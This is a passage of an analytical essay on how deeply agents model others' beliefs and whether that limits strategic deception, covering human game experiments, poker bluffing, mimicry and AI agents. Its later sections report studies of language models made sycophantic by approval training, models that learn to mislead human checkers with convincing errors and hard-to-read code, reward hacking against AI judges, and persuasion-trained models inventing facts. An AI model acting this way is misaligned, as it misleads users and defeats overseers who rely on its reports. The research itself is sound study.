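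A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reasoned, because different reasoning can lead to the same number. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) therefore had 88 students play 16 different games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. Each player had a range to guess within and a multiplier, and earned more the closer their guess was to their partner's guess times that multiplier.

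Suppose Ann must guess between 100 and 500 and has a multiplier of 0.7, while Ben must guess between 300 and 900 and has a multiplier of 1.3. At depth 1, Ann expects Ben to guess at random. His average guess would be 600, so she guesses 420. At depth 2, she expects Ben to assume that *she* is guessing at random, with an average of 300. He would then guess 390, so she guesses 273. At depth 3 she guesses 382, and the equilibrium guess is 210. Over 16 games with different numbers, each depth produces a series of guesses that a person is very unlikely to make by chance.

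Almost half of the students (43) matched one of these series exactly in at least seven games. Of them, twenty had depth 1, twelve had depth 2, three had depth 3, and eight played the equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which ranges and multipliers each student looked up on the screen. When they combined these records with the guesses and applied a stricter test, only one student still clearly had depth 3.

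The guessing game involves multiplication, which might stop people before they run out of strategic ideas. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) uses a game that needs no multiplication. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. The obvious request is 20, so a player of depth 1 asks for 19, a player of depth 2 for 18, and so on.

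Of 108 economics students, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The remaining 20% asked for less, but they often described their choice as a guess, and only one student explained a request of 16 as four steps of reasoning. People didn't reason more deeply when Arad and Rubinstein made 20 a more attractive starting point or, in another version, removed the cost of asking for less.

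Choo and Kaplan question this reading of the game in *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*. They repeated the game and added two variations with the same equilibrium but different predictions for each depth of reasoning. They found that step-by-step reasoning did not predict behaviour consistently across the versions.

All these estimates rely on an assumption about how a depth-0 player behaves. In 2015 the economist Terri Kneeland largely avoided this assumption by using "ring games", in which four players each choose an action. Player 1's earnings depend on player 2's action, player 2's on player 3's, and player 3's on player 4's. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Each person plays every position in two versions of the game that differ only in player 4's best action.

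Someone of depth 1 switches actions between the versions only as player 4. Someone of depth 2 also switches as player 3, because they expect player 4 to switch. Only someone of depth 4 or more switches as player 1, whose payoffs are the same in both versions. Kneeland estimated that 93% of people had a depth of at least 1, 71% at least 2, 44% at least 3, and 22% at least 4.

| Experiment | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Deeper or unclear |
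|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues, with an average of 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 25% | 13% | 7% deeper |
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford, guesses and searches combined | – | 33% | 16% | 1% | 11% equilibrium, 39% unclear |
| Arad and Rubinstein | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 20%, often guesses |
| Kneeland | 7% | 22% | 27% | 22% | 22% deeper |

The experiments disagree most about how many people reach depth 3 or above, with estimates ranging from 1% to 44%. The estimates are higher in the 11–20 game and the ring games, the two designs that make each further step easy to see.

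### Repeated games against one opponent

A deceiver and its target often interact repeatedly, so each can learn how the other thinks. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, tested 26 people in a hide-and-seek game. A hider chose one of two places, and the participant had 1.3 seconds to guess which. The participants believed they were playing each other, but the hiders were computer programs. One chose randomly, with a 65% chance of picking one particular place. The others learned from the participant's choices, at depths 0, 1 and 2. Each game lasted 60 rounds.

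Participants beat the biased program and the depth-0 and depth-1 programs, and broke even with the depth-2 program. A model of a depth-2 player fitted their choices best. A later paper by the same group put the shares at 59% for depth 2 and 26% for depth 1, with almost none at depth 3.

The participants also played the same programs, with the same feedback, while believing they were choosing between two slot machines. This time they lost on average, and models that don't reason about another mind fitted their choices better. They did just as well as before against the biased program, so boredom or tiredness probably doesn't explain the difference, although they always played the slot machine version second. People who could reason at depth 2 did not do so when they thought they were facing a machine. For the relative-depth claim, this means a person's effective depth as a target depends partly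 on whether they think they are facing a mind.

In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) modelled how people adjust to an opponent's depth of reasoning. They tested 553 people in variants of rock-paper-scissors and explained their choices with a model called CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment). In this model, a player tracks how often each move has come up, giving more weight to recent rounds. The player uses this record to predict what opponents of different levels would do next, compares these predictions with the opponent's actual move, and updates a probability for each level. The player then chooses the best reply to the combined prediction.

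Suppose that both players have mostly played paper. A level-0 opponent repeats paper. A level-1 opponent expects the player to repeat paper, so it plays scissors. A level-2 opponent expects the player to use scissors against its own paper, so it plays rock. If each type makes its typical move 60% of the time and each other move 20% of the time, a single rock raises the probability of level 2 from one-third to 60%. A second rock in the same situation raises it to 82%, and the player should choose paper because the opponent will probably play rock again.

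CHASE counts levels from a different starting point than Devaine and colleagues do. Its level-1 player tallies the opponent's moves and plays whatever beats the most common one, a strategy that Devaine and colleagues count as depth 0, so level 3 in CHASE is depth 2. With this correction, the two studies agree. In the experiments with programmed opponents, Buergi and colleagues estimated that 79% of people could reach depth 2 [level 3], and around 80% adapted successfully to all three types of opponent they faced. Those opponents never went beyond depth 1 [level 2], so nobody had a reason to go deeper than depth 2.

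The same correction might apply to games played once, since a level-1 player doesn't have to attribute beliefs to anyone. If so, the table above gives one more layer of belief than people actually track.

Nagel's players did not reason more deeply over four rounds, but they faced a group whose guesses kept falling. In Buergi and colleagues' experiment, a single opponent stayed at the same level for 40 rounds. People took longer to choose when they used higher levels, which suggests that each extra step takes effort. They also differed greatly in how much evidence they needed before they adjusted to the opponent. A deceiver that changes its approach before a slow learner adjusts could therefore beat someone capable of reasoning just as deeply.

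Other primates do worse at the hide-and-seek game. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, tested 39 animals from seven species, from lemurs to chimpanzees. A familiar keeper hid food in one hand, following a program's instructions. The animals did well when the keeper favoured one hand, but lost to programs of depths 0 and 1.

Monkeys and lemurs mostly seemed to learn by trial and error. Great apes behaved more as if they expected the keeper to react to their choices, and Devaine and colleagues place this behaviour between depths 0 and 1. They found no strong evidence that any of the species tracked beliefs about beliefs. But the apes may have misunderstood the game. Their choices fitted a cooperative game better than a competitive one, perhaps because the keeper normally fed them.

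### Stories with nested beliefs

Story tests suggest that people can reason more deeply than they do in games. In 1985 Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer told children a story about John and Mary, who meet an ice-cream man in a park. He says he will stay there all afternoon, and Mary goes home to fetch money. The man then tells John that he is moving to the church. On his way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know this. Later, John hears that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream. The children were asked where John thinks she has gone.

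The answer is the park, because John thinks that Mary thinks the man is still there. This is a second-order question, so answering it takes depth 2. Children could answer correctly from about the age of six or seven under the easiest conditions, yet depth 1 was the most common result among the university students whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford tested.

Adults can manage longer chains. In 1998 Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall read stories to students and asked them about the characters' thoughts. The students did fairly well up to fourth-order questions and much worse on fifth-order ones. They had less trouble with similarly long chains of plain facts, so memory probably wasn't the main problem. Some researchers count orders of intentionality, so a "fifth-order" question may have only four layers of belief.

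Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues reported an even higher limit in 2015. They suspected that long sentences such as "Ann thinks that Ben knows that Carol wants…" made the earlier tests harder than following the same relationships in everyday life. So they presented some stories as acted scenes, in which viewers had to infer the characters' thoughts from their words and actions. People did well with up to seven layers, and the acted scenes seemed easier than narration.

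In 2023 Rob Wilson and colleagues showed that such scores were too high. In many of the earlier tests, people could find the right answer without following every layer. For example, when choosing between two long statements about who thinks what, they might only need to notice that one got a simple detail wrong. Wilson's team rewrote the tests to block these shortcuts. At five layers, people answered 80% of the original questions correctly but only 17% of the new ones.

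In a second experiment, people answered 15% of the new five-layer questions correctly under ordinary conditions. Others, who were given a large bonus for accuracy, unlimited time and help with a strategy for working through the layers, answered 45% correctly. Some people can follow five layers, but most cannot do so easily, and much of the ability seen in the earlier story tests was due to the questions used.

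### What people can do and what they do

Removing the shortcuts closes much of the gap between stories and games. The rest may arise because people don't always use as many layers of reasoning as they can. A story question specifies how many layers to follow, whereas a player has to decide when to stop, and reasoning through too many layers can be a mistake.

In the 11–20 game, for instance, the students' own choices determine what each request would have earned on average against them:

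| Request | Depth | Chance of the bonus | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 6% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 12% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 30% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 32% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 6% | 16.2 |

A student who could reason through all nine steps would have done best to stop after three. A request of 17 could therefore have come from someone who could go no further or from someone who saw no point in doing so. Similarly, the best guess in Nagel's two-thirds groups was about 25, close to the guess for depth 2.

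The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta theorize that people take another step of reasoning only if it seems worth the effort. In their theory, the depth at which people play also depends on the depth they expect from their opponent. Someone who understands the game to depth 4 but thinks the opponent has depth 1 will play at depth 2. Alaoui and Penta point to several experiments, including their own, in which changing people's beliefs about their opponents changed the depth they appeared to have. In one, by Marina Agranov and colleagues, students made lower guesses when they thought they were playing against graduate students trained in game theory.

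This makes the differences between groups in Camerer and colleagues' estimates harder to interpret. The game theorists may have guessed low because they could reason further than other people, because they knew they were playing against game theorists, or both. The effect of higher stakes is ambiguous too, since players may think harder themselves and also expect others to do so. Camerer and colleagues note that people sometimes take more steps when they also have to state what they expect others to choose.

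Limited capacity still plays a part. Most people failed Wilson and colleagues' five-layer questions even with a bonus and unlimited time, and the questions did not require guessing how far anyone else would reason. But the limit is not a fixed number of layers, because help with the method greatly improved the results.

If the ceiling claim is true, the deceptions open to an agent depend on its capacity, so low scores in a game are poor evidence that it could not carry out a deeper one. Under the relative-depth claim, whether a target falls for a deception depends on the depth the target uses at the time. A deceiver therefore has reason to seem simple as well as to reason deeply, since people put less effort into outguessing an opponent they think is simple.

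### How stable a person's depth is

If depth were a fixed trait, researchers could measure it in one game and use it to predict behaviour in others. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this in 2015. They had the same people play a family of guessing games, like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, and a family of games in which players gain by undercutting each other, as in the 11–20 game.

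People's estimated depths in the undercutting games did not correlate with their depths in the guessing games. Even knowing which of two people appeared deeper in one family of games did not help predict which would appear deeper in the other. Depths were fairly consistent across games within one family but not within the other. Separate tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict people's depths either.

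Story tests may be no better at predicting how people play. Participants in the 2014 hide-and-seek study also took a false-belief test and answered questions like those Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall had used. Devaine and colleagues found no significant link between success in the game and these scores, working memory or empathy. With only 26 participants, they could have missed a modest link.

Part of this instability could come from differences in how deeply people do reason in each game, not in how deeply they can. A person may expect opponents to reason more deeply in one game than in another, or may find the next step easier to see. The average depth of a large group is more predictable. When Camerer and colleagues estimated the average from four sets of games and used it to predict choices in a fifth, the predictions were only a little less accurate than when they estimated it from the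 fifth set itself. An agent that deceives many people could therefore rely on an average depth of around 1.5 in games like these, but predicting whether a particular person would see through a particular deception would require testing that person on a very similar task.

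## Deception that needs no nested beliefs

If many real agents deceive by habit, like the Pavel who had only learned how Trofim reacts, then the claim that the depth of belief modelling limits strategic deception fails. Poker is a good place to look for such agents because bluffing is part of playing well, and in a small enough version of the game we can calculate exactly how often a player should bluff.

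### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn (1950), in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to a game he could solve completely. Two players each put one unit in the pot and draw a card from a pack containing only a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 either bets one more unit or passes. After a bet, player 2 can call by matching it, or fold and lose the unit they put in. After a pass, player 2 can either pass too or bet, and if player 2 bets, player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

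The jack always loses when the players compare cards, so a bet with the jack is a bluff that wins only if the other player folds. The table shows how often each player bets or calls at equilibrium, in the form used in *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026). Player 1 can choose any α from 0 to 1/3.

| Decision | With the jack | With the queen | With the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets first | α | never | 3α |
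| Player 1 passes, then calls a bet | never | 1/3 + α | always |
| Player 2 bets after a pass | 1/3 | never | always |
| Player 2 calls a bet | never | 1/3 | always |

Suppose player 1 has passed with the queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 bets with every king and a third of jacks, so one bet in four is a bluff. If player 1 calls, she wins 2 units a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest, an average loss of 1, which is the same as she loses by folding. She would do better to call every time if player 2 bluffed more often, and to fold every time if he bluffed less often. Similar calculations give the other fractions.

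Player 1 loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, which Kuhn thought was plausibly the price of having to act first. The loss is the same for every value of α, and it is easiest to check when α is 0 and player 1 always passes first:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | What happens after the pass | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | player 2 passes | −1 |
| jack | king | player 2 bets, player 1 folds | −1 |
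| queen | jack | player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, player 1 calls 1/3 of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| queen | king | player 2 bets, player 1 calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| king | jack | player 2 bluffs 1/3 of the time, player 1 always calls | +4/3 |
| king | queen | player 2 passes | +1 |

The six results add up to −1/3, and the six deals are equally likely, so the average is −1/18.

At equilibrium, player 2 loses 1 unit on average with the jack after a pass, whether he bets or passes, so bluffing gains him nothing on that hand. It helps him when he holds the king, because player 1 has to call some bets in case they are bluffs. If player 2 never bluffed, player 1 could fold the queen to every bet, and against player 1's best reply, player 2 would lose at least 1/18 of a unit per hand instead of winning 1/18.

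Player 1 can also mislead by passing with the king, which Kuhn calls underbidding. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) finds elements of deceptive behaviour in these strategies, but a player needs only the table and a die to follow them. If player 2 holds the jack and player 1 passes, player 2 rolls the die and bets if it shows a one or a two. The explanation of why the bluff works refers to what player 1 thinks, but player 2 can carry it out at depth 0.

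### How programs learn to bluff

Poker programs usually find such strategies by playing against themselves. One standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program starts by choosing every action equally often for both players. After each round, it calculates at every decision point how much better or worse each action would have done than the current strategy, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies used so far approaches an equilibrium.

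For example, suppose that both players are still choosing at random and player 2 has the jack after a pass. Player 1 calls half of all bets, so a bluff loses 2 half the time and wins 1 half the time, an average of −0.5. Passing always loses 1, so betting gains regret and player 2 bluffs more. The same updates lead player 1 to call more often with the queen. Once she calls too often, a bluff does worse than a pass and player 2 bluffs less. Both frequencies keep changing, but their averages settle at equilibrium values. The program stores regrets for each combination of cards and bets, none of which describes what a player believes.

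Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used regret minimisation in Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and in Pluribus, which did the same in six-player games in 2019. Programs like these treat every hand as a separate encounter, as Murgoci and colleagues point out, so they learn nothing about a particular opponent from earlier hands. Within a hand, both programs calculated which cards each player might hold given the betting. For the program's own cards, the odds are those a well-informed opponent would give, which is the closest either program came to a second-order belief. But the odds came from the program's own strategy, so they would have been the same against any opponent.

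### Mimicry and learned disguises

Natural selection can produce deceptive signals in a similar way. Many harmless hoverflies have the black and yellow stripes of wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave them alone. Females of some *Photuris* firefly species mimic the flashes that females of other species use to answer males, then eat the males that approach. Hoverflies that looked more like wasps left more descendants, so a hoverfly doesn't need to know what a bird expects. As with bluffing, frequency matters, because a bird that kept finding stripes without stings would have no reason to avoid them.

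Reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats what has earned it rewards, sometimes has the same result. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which four blue players try to drag a general off the map and one red player tries to find and shoot him. A green player only harvests wood. Blue players can't see anyone else's team, so they must infer it from behaviour.

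Green players became increasingly misleading about their role, although they received no reward for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that green players did this to survive, because red players posed as green and made blue players hostile to anyone who looked green. Each agent had a separate module that predicted others' beliefs, but it had no effect on green's rewards. Red players without a reward for deception did not learn to deceive, so agents don't reliably learn deception through trial and error, even when they have something to hide.

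### Language models trained on approval

Developers commonly train language models to give answers that people rate highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people prefer some kinds of wrong answer, training makes those answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for answers that agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer *y* is

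new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β·r(y))

where r(y) is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time, and that agreeing earns 1 point more. Training with β = 1 raises the share of agreement to 64%, and β = 2 raises it to 83%. The formula contains the ratings but nothing about the user's mind. It also shows when the effect disappears, since training of this kind can't amplify an answer that the model never gives.

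Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to spot. They gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests people tried.

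However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious flaws in the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that assigned rewards was given no story at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, and better evidence of what happens when a model cannot learn the truth but can still earn approval.

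The same incentive has since appeared with AI judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. As training went on, the judge accepted more of the answers even though fewer of them were correct.

These experiments don't show that the language models lacked a model of other minds, and some language models can answer questions about false beliefs. But the training would favour a convincing error whether or not the model had worked out why people found it convincing.

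### Definitions based on intention

Defenders of the ceiling claim can reply that none of these cases is strategic deception, because nothing in them aims to create a false belief. On that view, the hoverfly and the player with the die mislead without deceiving.

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that keeps intention but tests for it through behaviour. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets it out, an agent S deceives a target T about a statement if:

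- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes the statement and it is false, and
- S does not believe the statement.

Roughly, S intends an outcome if S would be content to choose a different policy if that outcome were guaranteed either way. Suppose that S is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat, and that T attacks only if S retreats. At equilibrium, S defends even when weak. If T were certain not to attack, S would go back to the honest policy of retreating when weak. So S defends with the intention of preventing an attack. When S is weak, T doesn't attack because it falsely believes that S is strong, so S has deceived T.

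This definition excludes Steffi's accidental remark about Lewis, because she was not trying to influence what Paul did. It excludes honest mistakes, because a speaker who believes the false statement fails the third condition. It also excludes the hoverfly, which would keep its stripes even if birds had stopped eating flies. But it includes the equilibrium bluff, which an agent can learn without modelling anyone's beliefs. So an intention-based definition isn't enough to defend the ceiling claim.

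Kuhn poker also raises the question of whether the target's belief is false. If player 1 holds the queen, she thinks a king and a jack are equally likely before player 2 bets. After the bet, she puts the chance of a king at 75%, which is correct on average. But when player 2 has the jack, the bet has moved her estimate away from the truth, and if she folds, she acts as if he had the king. She then has a false belief if believing something means acting as if it were true, but not if it means being sure of it.

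Trained models are harder to classify because a finished model may no longer adjust to rewards. If people approved every answer, further training would stop favouring convincing errors, but the finished model might keep producing them. The result of the test for intention therefore depends on whether one applies it to the model or to the training that shaped it.

Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the agent to represent the target's false belief as a means to its goal. This would rule out deception at depth 0, but not a double bluff at depth 1.

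### Harm without intended deception

Deception can mislead its target in the same way whether or not it was intended. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far that number rose. When jurors started with a 10% likelihood of convicting, 100 steps of training increased the number of invented facts from about one per trial to more than six.

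With more training, the prosecutors also accepted more invented claims as true when Wei and colleagues showed them these claims next to the real evidence. Some of the prosecutors' own invented claims were therefore probably errors that they did not recognise as false. An intention-based definition of deception would exclude those errors, even though the effect on the juror is the same. Further training made the models almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they still used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before.

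True statements can mislead without any plan to deceive. Suppose a user guesses that a rule allows only even numbers that go up by two, when it actually allows any increasing numbers. A chatbot that tends to agree offers 8, 10, 12 as an example. If only one in ten ordinary examples of the real rule would also fit the guess, a user who thinks the chatbot chose at random should multiply their odds on the guess by ten. A few more such examples would make the user nearly certain of the wrong rule. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational user, with no bias towards confirming evidence, could be misled this way.

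A low limit on an agent's modelling depth would not prevent any of these harms. Some defences work without establishing intent. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each mathematical answer, which kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early trials it learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

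### Deep reasoning compressed into a policy

An agent can also use nested beliefs during training and do without them afterwards. In the game with the general, Aitchison and colleagues gave some red players a bonus for misleading others about their role. For each action, a separate module estimated what another player would infer from it. The estimate took the form of a ratio:

ρ = chance of the action from a red player / chance of the action from a player of unknown role

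The second probability is an average over the three roles, weighted by how likely the other player thinks each one is. The bonus is −log ρ. If a red player would make a move 20% of the time and a player of unknown role would make it 40% of the time, ρ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The move would halve the probability the other player assigns to the agent being red, and the agent would receive a bonus of 0.69. For a move that doubled that probability, the bonus would be −0.69.

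Estimating that ratio requires depth 2, because the agent has to consider what others believe about it. But the bonus only changes which moves the agent learns to prefer in each situation. After training, the agent no longer needs the module and chooses its moves from what it has seen and remembered. The trained network has no built-in model of beliefs, though it may have developed one.

Blue players gave the correct role an average probability of 0.62 when they trained against these red players, compared with 0.71 against red players trained without the bonus. The bonus had a smaller effect on the game, raising red's average score from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 to 10, and only towards the end of training. These estimates are rough because each group had only four training runs.

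A fixed rule can replace the reasoning of the fruit buyer described earlier. When the apple is 7 steps away and the orange 3, a depth-2 buyer takes the apple only if it is worth more than about 8.4. A buyer who follows that rule without thinking about sellers makes the same choices and gets the same discount from the depth-1 seller.

### New targets and new situations

The rule stops working if the distances change. Suppose both fruits are 5 steps away and the buyer values apples at 8 and oranges at 2. Under the old rule, the buyer takes the orange. This loses 3 points, but the seller then charges only 3.75 for an apple, so the buyer finishes with 1.25. Taking the apple would have earned 3 points, and buying another at the seller's price of 6.25 would have brought the total to 4.75. A buyer who could still reason at depth 2 would recalculate and take the apple. The buyer who follows the fixed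 rule earns 3.5 points less, because hiding its preference for apples loses more points on the first fruit than it saves on the seller's price.

New targets cause a different kind of loss in Kuhn poker, where an equilibrium strategy remains safe but can miss winnings. Suppose player 1 always passes first and then calls every bet with the queen or king. An equilibrium player 2 still wins an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. But bluffing is now pointless, and a player 2 who noticed this and stopped bluffing would win 1/6, three times as much.

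Training can teach an agent to notice such habits without giving it an explicit model of beliefs. Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker network that also read the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card game, the network won 1.10 big blinds per hand (the standard unit of betting) from the weak opponents it had trained against. When they hid the record, it won 0.54. Against weak opponents it had never met, it won 1.16 with the record and 0.52 without. But almost all of these opponents followed a fixed style, and none changed its play in response to the network.

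Misleading habits can carry over to new tasks too. The models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also invented more facts when they tried to persuade someone to view a house or take nutritional advice, tasks they had not been trained on. In the larger of the two models, the number of invented facts more than doubled.

Explicit modelling should therefore help most when neither a stored habit nor a learned way of adapting fits the new case. Depth 1 likewise helped most in the negotiation simulations of de Weerd and colleagues when the board, chips and goals kept changing. The ceiling claim is most plausible for deceptions an agent has to work out for the first time, such as a double bluff in a kind of negotiation not covered in its training. For deceptions that training has already rewarded, a low score on nested-belief questions is little reassurance, because the agent may no longer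 need the reasoning those questions measure.

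## Measuring depth in learned agents

Researchers have to estimate the depth of a trained language model because nobody sets it, as a programmer does for an interactive POMDP agent. They ask the model questions about stories, have it play games in which each depth leads to a different move, or look for beliefs in its internal activity. Different tests can give very different results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered only 14.5% of the fourth-order questions in one recent test, but in another it chose the correct move almost nine times in ten, in games that called for depths of up to 10.

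### Story questions

Effective order, the measure that You and colleagues propose, counts the distinct events that settle a question's layers of belief. Here is a story in which three layers need three events:

1. Ann, Ben and Carol watch the cake go into the cupboard. Carol leaves.
2. Ann and Ben watch it go into the fridge. Ben leaves.
3. Ann moves it to the oven.

The question "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" has a belief order of three. Event 3 determines where Ann thinks the cake is, event 2 determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is, and event 1 determines where she thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is. The answer is the cupboard, and the effective order is also three.

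A reader could still answer correctly without following all three layers. Carol herself thinks the cake is in the cupboard, so ignoring Ann and Ben gives the right answer. To prevent this, the story can have Ann phone Carol after the last move to tell her the cake is in the oven, while Ben secretly listens. Carol now thinks "oven", and Ben knows that she does. But Ann doesn't know that Ben heard the call, so she still thinks that he thinks Carol thinks "cupboard". Leaving any of the three names out of the question now gives a wrong answer, either "oven" or "fridge".

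Few published questions require as many distinct events as they have layers of belief. You et al. checked the highest-order questions in three benchmarks against the events in their stories. In Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) needed four distinct events, and 89 needed no more than two. For 85% of them, the right answer was also the answer to a question with fewer layers or the place where the object really was. This was usually because two characters had watched the same event. In other stories the characters left at different times, but nothing moved in between. Of the second-order questions in the other two benchmarks, 36.2% in ToMi and 6.6% in ExploreToM needed two events.

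*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* uses handwritten stories that have the same weakness. In an audit where a language model marked the events, none of the statements with three or more layers needed a separate event for each layer. High scores on that test are therefore weak evidence of depth 3 or more.

You et al. then built their own benchmark, HOPTOM. They decided who would see what before writing the stories, so that each layer of a main question, which they call a certified question, depends on a different event. The benchmark has 200 stories, half of them in dialogue form, with 1,000 certified questions and 800 control questions that can be answered in a simpler way. Four leading models answered directly, without extended thinking, and 20 people answered questions on three of the stories. The table shows how often they got the certified questions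 right.

| Belief order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| People | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

Scores rose slightly at the fifth order, probably because of how You and colleagues built the questions. The deepest layer always depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right. The models also missed about a quarter of the first-order questions, so some of the difficulty comes from following a complicated story rather than from the nesting.

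The comparison between people and models is unfair to people, who had to answer nine questions about each story without rereading it, while the models had access to the text. People got more than 40% of the first-order questions wrong, which suggests that they had forgotten parts of the story. They also did much better at the third order than at the second, which a simple limit on depth would not explain. With only three stories, the details of a single plot can have a large effect. However, at the fourth order, people answered 41.7% of the control questions correctly but only 6.7% of the certified ones, which agrees with the work of Wilson's team on shortcuts in earlier tests.

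### Record-keeping and other aids

Much of the models' difficulty disappears when a program tracks who believes what. In HOPTRACE, a method from the same paper, a language model reads the story once and lists, for each move, the new location, who saw the move, who knew that they saw it, and whose own belief changed. An ordinary program then answers questions by searching back through these records. For "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?", it finds the latest record that counts for Ann, then the latest one that counts for Ann's view of Ben, and so on. The last record it finds contains the answer.

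The program has to start a new search for each layer. If it instead went back from Ann's latest information to Ben's and then to Carol's, it could pick an event that Ben saw without Ann knowing. You et al. tried this simpler search, and accuracy fell by 39.9 percentage points.

| Average of four models, certified questions | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
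| Step-by-step reasoning on request | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Best of three prompting methods | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| HOPTRACE | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| HOPTRACE with extended thinking | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the first includes the dialogues while the figures for the prompting methods and plain HOPTRACE cover only the narratives. Still, the same four models could appear shallow or fairly deep depending on which row is used.

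The program never makes a mistake in the search. When You and colleagues gave it correct records for 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when a model wrote the records. The errors in the second case came from misreading the story. Once they had the records, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could do the search unaided almost as well as the program, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash got only 29.2% and 34.4% right.

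The ceiling claim concerns the depth of the whole system, including any program the model can use. An agent that can write and run code could build a similar record-keeper for itself. A test of the model alone would then underestimate what the agent can do.

### Games that separate the depths

A story question tells the model how many layers to follow. In a game, the model has to choose a move, and the examiner works backwards from the move to the depth. This only works if different depths lead to different moves. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, call this requirement level-*k* distinguishability. If a(k) is the move of a player of depth *k*, as in the level-*k* model, a game can measure depths up to *K* only if

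a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

Some games that researchers have used fail this test early. Suppose two players secretly claim items from a pool of three books and two hats, and get what they claimed only if the pool covers both claims. A depth-0 player claims two books and a hat. A depth-1 player expects this and claims what is left, one book and one hat. A depth-2 player expects the depth-1 claim, so it claims two books and a hat, as the depth-0 player does. The announcement game has the same problem, since a sender who tells the truth could have depth 0, 3 or 4.

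Zhang and Sarkar designed a game that separates ten depths. In Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Players earn the number they pick, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's. A depth-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A deeper player expects both neighbours to be one level shallower and to pick the same number, *c*. That leaves three choices worth considering:

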